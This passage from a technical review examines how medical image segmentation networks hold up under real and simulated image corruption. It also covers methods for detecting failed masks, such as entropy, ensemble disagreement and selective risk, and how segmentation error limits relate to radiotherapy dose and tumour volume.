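| Mask2Former | Blood | 0.750 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Mask2Former | Smoke | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Mask2Former | Dim light | 0.741 | 0.806 | 0.865 |

Simulated smoke improved UNet++ about three-quarters as much as real smoke did, and Mask2Former just as much. Simulated dim light gave about half the improvement of real dim light. Simulated blood gave Mask2Former half the improvement of real blood and UNet++ almost none of it, though UNet++ had little to gain. So a crude simulation can be nearly as good as real damage of one kind and clearly worse for another.

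A simple simulation of dim light, for example, can leave out noise. When a scene gets darker, a camera raises its sensitivity, which also adds noise. A program that only multiplies the pixel values by 0.5 darkens the picture without adding this noise. Ding and colleagues make this criticism of ImageNet-C and similar tests, which change one property of an image at a time.

The entries to the SegSTRONG-C challenge support the same conclusion, although each team submitted only one. Team SK trained with artificially darkened images and scored 0.537 in real dim light, lower than the 0.697 of a plain U-Net with standard augmentation. Team ICVS-2AI did not simulate darkness and had the best score in dim light, 0.910. It also had the best score under smoke, 0.966. It simulated smoke with a generative network trained on 220 smoky and 1,496 clear images of keyhole surgery, while three teams that simulated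 smoke with fixed rules scored between 0.933 and 0.945.

The challenge's headline average Dice of 0.939 combines the scores of the best team under each of the three conditions, while the best single entry averaged 0.930. All teams knew in advance that the test would include blood, smoke and dim light, so neither figure is strong evidence of how well models handle unexpected damage.

Filmed fog and fake blood are also imitations. In real operations, smoke rises where a hot instrument touches tissue, so it tends to appear with certain instrument positions. Ding and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid natural video, because the instrument's position might cause the error instead of the smoke. But a model used in practice also has to handle smoke and instrument positions that occur together.

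One check used videos of real operations and a network that detects instruments without outlining them. Adding simulated blood and smoke to the training data raised its detection score from 0.761 to 0.778 over the whole test set, but only from 0.738 to 0.740 on frames with smoke alone, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The training videos already contained real smoke, which probably left little for the simulation to add. Teams in the ROBUST-MIS challenge also trained on real operations, which may explain why blood caused so little trouble there.

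### Low doses and metal implants

No published study seems to have compared a model's segmentations of real low-dose CT scans with its segmentations of simulated low-dose scans of the same body. Muenzel and colleagues compared images of a pig but not a model's segmentations of them, and the Geneva and lymph node studies tested segmentation on simulated low-dose scans. CT dose should be the easiest case to settle, because a scanner can image the same body at several doses within minutes. Scans of animals at several doses already exist, so the comparison would be fairly easy to make.

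Metal is harder to study because implants aren't removed just to get a clean scan. For *ICD Lead and Primary Metal Artifact Detection and Inpainting*, researchers outlined the artefacts that implanted defibrillator wires had caused in the heart CTs of 12 patients, and pasted them onto artefact-free scans of 148 others. This produced 592 images with real artefact shapes and a known clean original. The researchers then segmented the four heart chambers with and without the artefact. The method still adds the metal after reconstruction, so the metal can't interact with the new patient's bones as it would in a scanner.

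In tests with real implants, the results depend strongly on where the images come from. A study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, summarised in *AI struggles with external spinal implant scans* (Yesil, 2026), tested a network that erases spinal implants from X-rays and fills in the bone behind them before segmentation. On images from the hospital that supplied the 2,486 internal cases, the network raised mean Dice from 0.814 to 0.870 and reduced the average error in the angle between the two lowest lumbar vertebrae from about 16 degrees to 4.7.

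On X-rays of 217 patients from another hospital, the angle error fell only from about 14 degrees to between 9.5 and 9.7, and the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of rejected X-rays fell by about the same share at both hospitals, 64 and 65 per cent. So the software accepted many more of the second hospital's X-rays than before, but measured them much less accurately than the first hospital's.

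Metal does not always have this effect. *Deep learning–based automatic measurement of spinal alignment and implant detection* used 4,585 X-rays of adolescents with scoliosis from ten institutions and reports average angle errors of 2.7 and 3.7 degrees, with or without implants. Its patients, implants and angles differ from those in the other study, so the contrast doesn't prove that more varied training images solve the problem. Both studies evaluate the network largely by angles, which can miss mask errors that don't change an angle.

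### Good scans of difficult patients

Networks can also score poorly on real scans for reasons unrelated to image quality. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Abdominal Organ Segmentation (RAOS) in the clinical scenario*, collected abdominal CT scans of 413 patients and grouped them by surgery. They trained seven networks on 220 patients with no organ tissue removed. nnU-Net's mean Dice was 0.867 on 67 similar patients, 0.841 on 22 patients with part of an organ removed, and 0.806 on 74 patients with a whole organ missing.

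Missing organs caused most of the drop in scores. All seven networks lost between 0.05 and 0.08 on patients with a missing organ, whereas partial removal changed the scores of four networks by about 0.002 or less. The networks often marked organs that had been removed. Averaged over eight organs, nnU-Net did this in 63 per cent of cases and the worst network in 94 per cent. Every network marked a left adrenal gland in every patient who had lost it.

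Part of the fall in Dice comes from the scoring, which gives zero to any mask predicted for a missing organ. About half of nnU-Net's drop comes from the gallbladder, prostate and seminal vesicles, which surgeons had removed in some of these patients. Its Dice for the spleen fell only from 0.959 to 0.954.

Simulated noise would not reveal this weakness, because it can occur even when the scans are sharp. RAOS also shows why a simple comparison of good and bad scans from an archive can mislead. Very ill patients are more likely to move during a scan and to have had surgery, so if a model does worse on their scans, motion may be only part of the reason.

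Scans can also be unfamiliar to a network without being of poor quality. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that rates how much a region near the hippocampus has shrunk. The network doesn't segment anything, but the 3,117 brain scans came from both research projects and ordinary clinics. The researchers measured its agreement with a radiologist by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

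After training on one research collection, the network scored 0.67 on other scans from that collection. It scored 0.64 at one outside clinic and 0.30 at another, where the images had visibly different contrast and the network consistently rated the shrinkage too low. Each clinic used a single scanner and protocol. Testing only at the first clinic would not have revealed the problem.

Replacing some of the research scans in the training set with an equal number of scans from other clinics raised the result from 0.30 to between 0.42 and 0.52. Adding a second research collection with similar protocols raised it only to 0.31. The researchers did not test simulated contrast changes, so it is unknown whether a simulation would have exposed the weakness beforehand.

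Twelve people also had two scans on each of three scanners in a single day, which is close to the ideal paired design. Ratings hardly changed between two scans on the same scanner, but for some people the ratings from one scanner differed noticeably from those from the other two. Their brains can't have changed in a day, so the scanner must have caused the difference. A segmentation study could use the same design.

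### The argument over simulation

Simulation lets researchers vary the severity of corruption while keeping the patient, anatomy and reference mask the same. A program can also make a thousand scans with severe motion artifacts from a hundred good ones, while a hospital might need years to collect as many.

Test sets of real degraded scans also tend to leave out the worst ones, because annotators can outline only what they can see. This happened in CMRxMotion's ranking and in the ultrasound study of cervical cancer. Testing on the remaining scans will probably underestimate how often a model fails. Simulation avoids this problem because the mask comes from the clean scan.

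The main objection to simulated corruptions is that they omit parts of how real scans degrade. They usually alter a finished image, so they miss the effects of reconstruction and of the camera's or scanner's automatic adjustments. They also apply damage independently of the patient, whereas in a hospital, large patients have noisier CT scans, breathless patients' hearts look blurred in their scans, and metal sits next to bone that surgeons have altered. Kang and colleagues' compound corruption combines noise, blur and uneven brightness, but nobody has shown that these occur together in CT at those strengths.

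Simulated and real tests can also rank methods differently. In Vaish and colleagues' prostate experiment, a developer using only the simulated test would have rejected CutMix, although it helped on real scans from other hospitals. Those scans were not especially poor in quality, so the result is evidence more about changing hospitals than about corruption.

The dim-light and blood results suggest that when a model's performance collapses under simulated corruption, there is good reason to look for the same failure in real scans. A good score under simulated corruption is much weaker evidence of safety, because real corruption may have properties that the simulation didn't reproduce.

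Much of the material for a direct test already exists. The CMRxMotion organisers have published their scans and archived many of the entries as programs anyone can run. A researcher could add simulated motion to the volunteers' good scans, have radiologists grade it on the same scale as the real motion, and run all the archived entries on both sets. If the entries lost similar amounts of accuracy and ranked in a similar order, simulated breathing would be a reasonable substitute for real motion in heart MRI. The severe scans would need new reference masks, perhaps from several experts working separately. For surgical video, the masks already exist, and a researcher would only need to add computer-generated smoke, blood and darkness to SegSTRONG-C's clean test recordings.

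## Can a system detect that its segmentation has failed?

Neither robust training nor simulated testing can rule out failures, so a hospital also needs to notice them when they happen. If the system flags a bad mask, someone has to redraw it or repeat the scan, which takes time, but a bad mask delivered without warning (a silent failure) may end up in a radiotherapy plan. Nobody has a reference mask for a new patient, so the system can't compute a Dice score and has to estimate the mask's quality from other evidence.

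### Checking the image, the model and the mask

The simplest check examines the image before segmentation. A program measures noise, sharpness or brightness, or a trained network grades the image, and the system rejects anything below a set limit. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes such tools for X-rays, developed with data from 39 centres in seven countries. An input check can run while the patient is still in the scanner, when repeating the scan is easy. But image quality is an imperfect guide to mask quality, since networks also fail on sharp scans.

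Other checks estimate how uncertain the model is. For each voxel, the network gives a probability p that the voxel belongs to the organ. The entropy of that probability is:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

If a network gives a voxel probability p of belonging to the target structure, the entropy of that prediction is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging the entropy over all voxels gives an uncertainty score for the whole scan. This score requires no extra training, but networks often assign high probabilities to wrong labels, so it can be low even when the segmentation has failed.

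An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The networks tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar images, so disagreement between their masks is a warning. This disagreement can be measured by the pairwise Dice, which is the average Dice score over all pairs of masks. If three networks produce masks whose pairs score 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40, the pairwise Dice is 0.60. A single network can imitate an ensemble through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and is normally used only during training. If dropout stays on afterwards, 10 or 30 runs on the same scan produce slightly different masks.

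Feature distance measures how far a scan lies from the training scans inside the network:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features that the network computes for the new scan, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training scans' features. A deviation from the mean counts for more in directions where the training scans' features vary little.

A third group of methods predicts the quality of the finished mask. In quality regression, a second network learns to predict the Dice score from an image and its mask. Reverse classification accuracy trains a separate segmentation model on only the new scan and its predicted mask, then tests that model on older scans with known outlines. If the model does badly on all of them, the predicted mask was probably wrong. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) is a later version of this method. For dental images, *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) combines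 the network's confidence, the sharpness of the mask's edges, the number of separate pieces and the plausibility of the area into a score from 0 to 100. The score could still be high if the network confidently produces a smooth mask of the right size in the wrong place.

### Calibration, ranking and the risk that remains

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the voxels labelled with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. The expected calibration error sorts n voxels into bins B_m by confidence and averages the mismatch:

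ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · | accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m) |

If a model is 95 per cent confident at every voxel and right at 85 per cent of them, its calibration error is 0.10. A low calibration error over all voxels doesn't guarantee that the system can identify patients whose segmentations have failed, because most voxels are easy background.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed mask has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, failed masks tend to have lower uncertainty scores than good ones.

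Neither measure says how bad the delivered masks are. For that, researchers use the selective risk, the average error of the masks that the system accepts. If r_i = 1 − Dice_i is the error for scan i, and the system accepts every scan whose confidence κ_i is at least τ, then:

Selective risk = (sum of r_i over accepted scans) / (number of accepted scans)

Coverage is the share of scans accepted, so the rejection rate is 1 minus the coverage. Suppose ten scans, ordered from highest to lowest model confidence, have Dice scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.91, 0.00, 0.88, 0.89, 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.15. For the fourth scan, the model produced an empty mask with high confidence.

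| Scans rejected | Coverage | Mean Dice of accepted scans | Selective risk | Lowest accepted Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Rejecting two scans removes two of the three failures. Rejecting three more makes the average worse, because their segmentations were good and the remaining failure, an empty mask, now counts for more. The system has to reject seven scans in total before it rejects the empty mask. With a perfect ranking, three rejections would have been enough, and the lowest accepted score would have been 0.80.

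### Comparing the checks

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer et al., 2024) tested most of these methods on six CT and MRI datasets. Five of the test sets included a change from the training data, such as new scanners, new hospitals or, in one case, simulated artefacts. The paper ranked the methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the selective risk over all rejection thresholds.

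The pairwise Dice of a five-network ensemble was the best method overall, and the pairwise Dice from repeated dropout was a close second. On the kidney tumour and Covid-19 datasets, the ensemble's average selective risk was more than 0.1 lower than that of a single network with averaged entropy, partly because ensembles produce better masks. Quality regression was often third but did worse on the prostate and Covid-19 scans, possibly because the prostate training set was so small.

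Feature distance did poorly at detecting failed segmentations, although on most datasets it was the best method for recognising scans that differed from the training data. The two tasks are separate because every scan from a new hospital may look unfamiliar while most of the masks are fine, and a familiar-looking scan can still produce a bad mask.

Ensembles also failed silently. In one kidney case, all the networks marked an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys, so their pairwise Dice was high and the check missed the error. In prostate scans with an unfamiliar coil, the masks were extremely poor but usually differed enough from one another for the check to catch them.

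Later work supports the use of disagreement. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks on different parts of its data to segment 126 structures, then tested them on outside CT and MRI scans. Disagreement detected failures, defined as structures with a Dice below 0.7, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94. For the 3D network, entropy reached only 0.73 on CT and 0.60 on MRI, lower than simply flagging small predicted structures (0.80 and 0.85). Reviewing the most uncertain fifth of the structures caught 81 per cent of the 3D network's failures. That would leave a failure rate of about 3 per cent among the unreviewed structures, compared with more than 10 per cent among all structures. However, these were ordinary diagnostic scans, and disagreement may detect failures less well on severely corrupted ones.

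### Does uncertainty rise as Dice falls?

A rejection rule helps with severe corruption only if the uncertainty score rises when the mask gets worse. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, examined this with brain tumour MRI. They trained three nnU-Nets with different random seeds and tested them on 271 held-out cases with Gaussian noise, a bias field, blur and contrast changes.

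Under the strongest bias field, a single network's Dice fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its calibration error rose by about 25 per cent, from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5 per cent. Disagreement between the three networks rose by 23 per cent under the bias field and 31 per cent under blur. Disagreement was much more sensitive to the corruption than the single network's average uncertainty.

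The test provides little evidence about severe corruption, though, because Dice fell by less than 0.02. The strongest noise had a standard deviation 0.20 times that of the brain's intensities, close to the mildest level used by Boone and colleagues. An average rise of 23 per cent also doesn't show that a threshold could separate patients whose segmentations failed from the rest. And Shet and colleagues measured uncertainty only in and around the predicted and reference tumours, so a hospital without a reference mask couldn't calculate the same number. The reference mask matters because their networks' errors were mostly missed tumour, and a region that every network misses lies outside the predicted mask.

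*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* used much stronger corruption. It tested a U-Net with attention gates, which suppress irrelevant regions, on artificial brain scans with simulated tumours. The network's whole-tumour Dice fell from 0.990 on clean slices to 0.486 at noise level 3 and 0.089 at level 5. The study then ran the network 30 times with dropout on 120 slices containing tumour and used the average entropy to find slices with Dice below 0.65. These are the results at level 3:

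| Corruption | Mean Dice with dropout | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Occlusion | 0.793 | 0.293 |
| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

Entropy helped detect failures under contrast and noise corruption but was misleading for the other four corruptions. Tumour size may be the reason. Entropy is highest along the edge of a mask, so a slice with a small tumour has low average entropy, and blur erases small tumours most easily. With mean Dice near 0.95, blur probably caused only a few failures, so the exact values are uncertain.

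The noise result is less reassuring than it looks. Averaging 30 dropout runs raised the Dice at noise level 3 from 0.486 to 0.911, so the uncertainty test no longer used the network that had failed. The study didn't measure uncertainty at levels 4 and 5, where the ordinary network scored 0.193 and 0.089. Its rejection experiment used only clean slices, and sending a quarter of them to an expert raised the mean Dice from 0.990 to 0.994.

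González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) found a similar reversal in an earlier study of lung CT, *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*. They added ghosting, spikes, blur and noise at three strengths to 39 test scans of Covid-19 patients. They then measured how well each method separated the altered scans from the originals, which tests whether it recognises artefacts rather than failed segmentations. Repeated dropout had an AUROC of 0.22, so the network usually appeared more certain about the corrupted scans than the clean ones. Feature distance had an AUROC of 0.83.

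Even feature distance accepted 45 per cent of the altered scans as normal, compared with 4 per cent of scans from two other Covid-19 datasets. Some of the accepted scans had good masks, but others, mostly with weak artefacts, had bad ones. A hospital that used this check to send clean and corrupted scans to different networks would therefore send many corrupted scans to the wrong one.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) tested a U-Net on video frames of robotic surgery with six corruption types at five levels. It counted an IoU below 0.75 (a Dice of about 0.86) as a failure, which means many of the failures were partial. The network's entropy detected failures with an AUROC of 0.48. For noise alone the AUROC was 0.32, although entropy had detected failures under noise quite well in the brain phantoms. A result for one corruption type therefore doesn't necessarily carry over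 to another model and task.

Pham and colleagues then trained a separate monitor on 22 measurements of each frame and its mask. Besides confidence, these include the mask's shape, how much it changed since the previous frame, and the image's blur and brightness. On corruption types left out of its training, the monitor's AUROC was 0.81. To check that it detected failures and not just corruption, they tested it on corrupted frames alone and got an AUROC of 0.95. But within each severity level, the AUROC was only 0.81 to 0.86. The overall figure is higher partly because the monitor can tell mild corruption from severe, and segmentation fails more often on severely corrupted frames.

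Entropy can be a good signal. On SAM 2, a version of the Segment Anything Model, the monitor reached 0.93, while the model's own entropy reached 0.99. Developers therefore need to test a failure check on the model it will monitor. The main results come from only three operations, so they could change considerably with other patients.

Results with real motion are more encouraging. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) combined two neural networks with a program that matches each scan to a library of labelled ones. It used brain MRI of 100 healthy adults, each scanned once while lying still, once while nodding five times and once while nodding ten times. The uncertainty of the combined tools correlated significantly with the severity of the motion artefacts. Nobody had outlined the hippocampus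 on these scans, so the experiment can't show whether the most uncertain scans also had the worst masks.

### Confident empty masks

Entropy can fall again as corruption gets worse. If noise lowers a network's probability for the voxels of an organ from 0.90 to 0.50 and then to 0.01, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 and then drops to 0.08. High entropy therefore indicates a problem while the organ is fading, but once the organ has vanished from the mask, low entropy wrongly suggests that the segmentation is reliable. This could explain some of the reversed results, but none of these studies tracked uncertainty until the mask was empty.

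Disagreement within an ensemble has the same weakness, because if all five networks return an empty mask, they agree perfectly. The Dice score for each pair is then 0/0, and a program that counts two empty masks as a match reports the highest possible confidence.

Hémon and colleagues calculate their uncertainty score by averaging over the predicted structure, so a structure that the network misses entirely has no score. The 3D network missed 88 structures entirely and the smaller version missed 75. The researchers left these out of the AUROC and reported them separately as undetectable. They make up only 2 or 3 per cent of all failures on these scans, but the share could be much larger under severe corruption, which often produces empty masks.

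For many organs, a simple check on the mask's volume can detect failure. Nearly everyone has a liver, so if an abdominal scan produces no liver mask, or one of 50 ml, the system should raise an alarm even if the network's confidence is high. The check requires information about which part of the body the scan covers and which organs surgeons have removed. It doesn't work for tumours, because an empty mask is correct for a patient without a tumour. For tumours, the only warning may come from a check on the input image, which doesn't depend on the mask.

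### Monitoring a whole set of scans

A hospital may also want to know whether its masks are getting worse overall, for example after a scanner upgrade. Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MID*, compare a new set of images and masks with a reference set that experts have outlined. A pretrained network turns each image and each mask into a list of numbers. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to each set and calculates the distance between them:

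MID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^{1/2} Σ_Q Σ_P^{1/2})^{1/2} )

P is the reference set, Q is the new set, and μ and Σ are their means and covariances. The new scans don't need reference masks.

Expert masks of 56 organ groups were damaged in five ways at three strengths. The rank correlation between MID and mean Dice was −0.55, so MID generally rose as the masks got worse, but not reliably enough to replace Dice. The correlation was weakest when parts of the mask were missing (−0.42). In a separate test on prostate MRI, MID rose steadily with simulated ghosting, noise and motion. The images themselves changed in that test, so MID would probably have risen somewhat even if the masks had stayed correct.

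MID compares whole distributions, so it can't detect a failed segmentation in a single patient. A few terrible masks among hundreds of good ones would hardly change it. It also includes only structures that appear in a mask, so an empty mask contributes nothing. A hospital that uses MID for monitoring after release should therefore count empty masks separately.

### The worst case after rejection

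With a rejection rule, the masks that matter most are the bad ones that get through. Suppose researchers test a model and its rule on 100 scans with each of three corruptions:

| Corruption | Failed masks | Scans rejected | Failures caught | Scans accepted | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 20 | 25 | 18 | 75 | 2 |
| Motion | 90 | 98 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Metal | 10 | 5 | 2 | 95 | 8 |

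The rule catches 110 of the 120 failures (92 per cent), but only 2 of the 10 caused by metal. Metal therefore replaces motion as the worst condition, with 8 failures among its 95 accepted masks. The rule catches all 90 failures caused by motion, but the system then accepts only 2 in 100 of those scans, so it is practically useless for patients who move.

The surgical study shows the same effect with real results. Pham and colleagues set one alarm threshold so that the monitor would miss 10 per cent of all failures on corrupted frames. It missed 5 per cent of failures at the highest severity level and 51 per cent at the lowest, so the worst-case miss rate across severity levels occurred on the least corrupted images. At level 3, the same threshold also raised false alarms on 40 per cent of the correctly segmented frames.

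Setting a separate threshold for each severity level brought the miss rate close to 10 per cent at each one. But false alarms on corrupted frames rose from 18 to 34 per cent overall, and from 13 to 59 per cent at the lowest level. In an operating theatre, the system would also have to estimate each frame's severity before choosing a threshold, because nobody labels the frames.

A test report should state the coverage, the number of silent failures and the lowest score among accepted scans for each corruption type and severity level. If it gives only the lowest score, a developer can improve the result by rejecting almost everything. Counting every rejected scan as zero, as the ROBUST-MIS challenge did with missing results, treats a warning as no better than a silent failure.

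The report should also include the model's worst-case score without the rejection rule, since a reviewer may overlook a warning. Researchers need to set the rejection threshold before the test, using data from other patients. What counts as a failure depends on how much error is acceptable for the clinical task.

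## How large an error is too large for clinical use?

An error that gives a Dice score of 0.80 can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the size of the structure, where the error is and how the mask will be used. Researchers have therefore tried to base error limits on clinical consequences, such as a changed radiotherapy dose or a wrong tumour volume, and on expert judgement. Dice predicts some of these much better than others.

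### Two spheres and one millimetre

Suppose a model outlines a spherical organ of radius R, but draws the boundary too far in by a distance d all the way round. The predicted sphere then lies wholly inside the reference, and:

Dice = 2(R − d)³ / ( (R − d)³ + R³ )

With d = 1 mm, Dice is 0.97 for a sphere of radius 50 mm and 0.68 for one of radius 5 mm. When d is small relative to the radius R, the loss in Dice is roughly 1.5 × d/R, so the same shift causes about ten times the loss in a sphere with a tenth of the radius. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) notes the same effect in real scans, where differences between observers reduce Dice less for larger regions.

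A Dice floor of 0.80 would allow the boundary to shift inward by 6.3 mm in the large sphere but only 0.6 mm in the small one, which is less than the width of many CT voxels. A distance limit, by contrast, can be too lenient for small structures. A 3 mm shift leaves the large sphere with a Dice of 0.91, but the small one loses 94 per cent of its volume and scores 0.12. Using both limits helps because Dice is stricter for small structures and distance is stricter for large ones.

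Neither limit accounts for whether a mask is too small or too large. A tumour mask that is too small can leave cancer untreated, while one that is too large exposes healthy tissue to radiation. The review *From Vision to Context* (2026) points out that both errors can give the same Dice score. All 13 of the studies it covers on prompt-driven tumour outlining reported Dice, and none examined how segmentation errors affected the radiation dose.

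### Change in radiotherapy dose

Suppose a tumour lies beside the spinal cord, and the planned dose falls by 3 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) per millimetre away from the tumour. If the cord's outline is 2 mm too small on that side, the plan understates the cord's maximum dose by 6 Gy. This matters because damage at one point of the cord can paralyse the body below it. By contrast, a 10 mm error at the far edge of the liver, where the dose is low and even, barely changes the liver's average dose.

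*Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* (Marquez, Wooten and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely geometric agreement tracks differences in dose in 287 head and neck treatment plans. It compared 4,995 automatic outlines of healthy organs with the versions that staff had checked and corrected where needed, using the same plan to find the dose to each. Dice explained only 9 per cent of the variation in the difference in maximum dose, and surface Dice explained 14 per cent. Staff had left 57 per cent of the outlines unchanged, which weakens the correlation, but among pairs whose doses differed by at least 1 Gy, Dice explained even less (6 per cent).

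In one patient, the two outlines of the brain had a Dice score of 0.99, yet their maximum doses differed by 8 Gy because the automatic outline reached into a high-dose region at the bottom. In another patient, two outlines of a cochlea had a Dice score of 0.61, and their doses differed by 0.31 Gy.

Distance from the treated volume was a better warning sign. Of 229 organs whose dose differed by at least 2 Gy, 223 lay within 2.5 cm of that volume. But at four other institutions, only 32 of 53 such organs were that close, so a hospital can't safely skip distant organs.

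Results from the pelvis are similar. In *A combined automatic organ at risk contouring and synthetic Computed Tomography solution*, organs had average Dice scores from 0.38 to 0.93, but most average dose differences were 1 Gy or less. The bowel region had a Dice score of 0.91, but its near-maximum dose was off by more than 2 Gy on average. That error depended strongly on how far down the bowel outline extended.

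Dice seems to predict dose changes better for the tumour target than for healthy organs, perhaps because planners shape the dose around the target. For rectal cancer, *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* reports a correlation of 0.63 between Dice and the change in how closely the dose fits the target. For healthy organs, the relationship is inconsistent. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* found a moderate correlation between Dice and the dose difference in the right parotid, a salivary gland, but not in the left.

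A dose-based error limit must also account for how close the organ already is to its maximum permitted dose. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* (Wong, Shum and colleagues, 2026) gives an average dose limit of 25 Gy when both parotid glands are to be spared. An outline that understates the average dose by 2 Gy could hide a breach of this limit if the true average is 26 Gy, but makes little difference if it is 10 Gy.

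The direction of the error matters here too. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* found dose and volume differences within 5 per cent for 88.1 per cent of structures. Of all breaches of dose limits, 24.6 per cent appeared only with the automatic outlines and 1.7 per cent only with the manual ones. The first kind is a false breach, which may lead a planner to lower the dose to the tumour needlessly, while the second is a missed breach, which can injure the patient.

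Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, combined these considerations into separate limits for each organ. They manually altered expert outlines of 17 structures in and around the brain, calculated new treatment plans, and graded each outline green, yellow or red on four measures of geometry and dose. Green counted as 0 points, yellow as 1 and red as 3, and a total of 3 or more made the outline critical. Of the 507 outlines, 180 were critical. They concede that their thresholds may look arbitrary because, apart from the established dose limits, there is no consensus on how large a change in dose is acceptable.

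### Error in a measured volume

When doctors use a mask to measure a tumour, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If FP is the volume wrongly marked as tumour, FN the tumour volume missed, P the predicted volume and R the reference volume, then:

Dice = 1 − (FP + FN)/(P + R),  volume error = P − R = FP − FN

For a Dice score of D, the measured volume P must lie between D/(2 − D) and (2 − D)/D times the reference volume R. At a Dice score of 0.80, the measured volume can be anything from 33 per cent too small to 50 per cent too large. The Dice score must reach about 0.89 to rule out a volume error above 25 per cent.

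In *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models*, Kataria, Sabin and colleagues (2026) compared Dice scores with errors in tumour volume for 489 cancer patients who had whole-body PET/CT scans. Patients with higher Dice scores usually had smaller percentage errors in volume (a rank correlation of −0.75). But 41 patients had a Dice above 0.80 and a volume error above 25 per cent, and another 41 had a Dice below 0.80 and a volume error within 25 per cent. The researchers chose both thresholds as illustrations, not as clinical limits. The network's pretraining had included the same patients, so errors on new patients may be larger.

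The volume error in millilitres had almost no correlation with Dice (−0.08). A 50 per cent error in a 10 ml tumour is 5 ml, while a 5 per cent error in a 1,000 ml tumour burden is 50 ml. Only one patient was both among the 25 with the largest errors in millilitres and among the 25 with the largest percentage errors. Anyone setting a limit on volume error therefore has to decide which of the two measures affects treatment.

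*Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (Slachta, Halaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the RANO 2.0 criteria, under which a rise of at least 50 per cent in the volume that takes up contrast agent counts as progression, and a fall of at least 50 per cent as a partial response. Suppose a glioma stays at 20 ml, but a model marks 16 ml on the first scan and 24 ml on the second. The tumour then appears to have grown by 50 per cent, enough to count as progression. If the masks are wrong only in size, their Dice scores are 0.89 and 0.91, which most researchers would call good.

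When two scans are compared to measure how a tumour has changed, an error that differs between them is more dangerous than one that affects both in the same proportion. If a model marks 20 per cent too little on both scans, the percentage change is still correct. But if noise on the follow-up scan alone halves the mask of a stable tumour, the patient appears to be responding to treatment. Slachta and colleagues consider systematic errors more dangerous than random ones, which can average out over a series of scans, but a comparison of two scans leaves little room for averaging.

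### Disagreement between experts

Another approach is to require a model to agree with an expert as closely as a second expert does. Hémon and colleagues made this comparison on ten cone-beam CT scans, which radiotherapy staff take at the treatment machine and which have relatively poor image quality. On the digestive organs, two observers agreed with each other at a Dice of 0.847. The 3D network fell short of this standard, agreeing with the observers at 0.795.

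The amount of disagreement indicates what people can achieve, not what the patient needs, and some of it comes from plain mistakes. Strijbis, Gurney-Champion and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of annotation imperfections and auto-curation*, studied parotid outlines that 18 oncologists had drawn for real treatments. Two specialists reviewed 40 outlines from the quarter that agreed least with a network's prediction and 25 from the quarter that agreed most. They found at least one substantial fault, such as a missing lobe, in 75 per cent of the first group and in none of the second.

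*Deep Learning-Based CT Segmentation of a Non-radiopaque Hydrogel Rectal Spacer* set its accuracy limits before testing, so they could not be chosen to fit the model's results. It required a Dice of at least 0.75 and an average surface distance of at most 2 mm, based partly on how much experts disagree about structures in the pelvis. But the spacer, a gel that separates the rectum from the prostate, is invisible on CT, so disagreement about visible organs is a weak guide to how accurately it must be segmented.

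Experts would probably disagree more on corrupted scans, so a limit based on their disagreement would become more lenient. But the spinal cord is just as sensitive to radiation when the scan is noisy, so for treatment decisions it makes more sense to base the limit on disagreement on clean scans and use the same limit on corrupted ones.

### Correction time and acceptance

If an expert will correct every mask, the correction time may matter more than the error itself. At the hospital of Slachta and colleagues, outlining a glioblastoma once took about 45 minutes with semi-automatic software. It now takes about 3 minutes, because of newer tools and more skilled staff.

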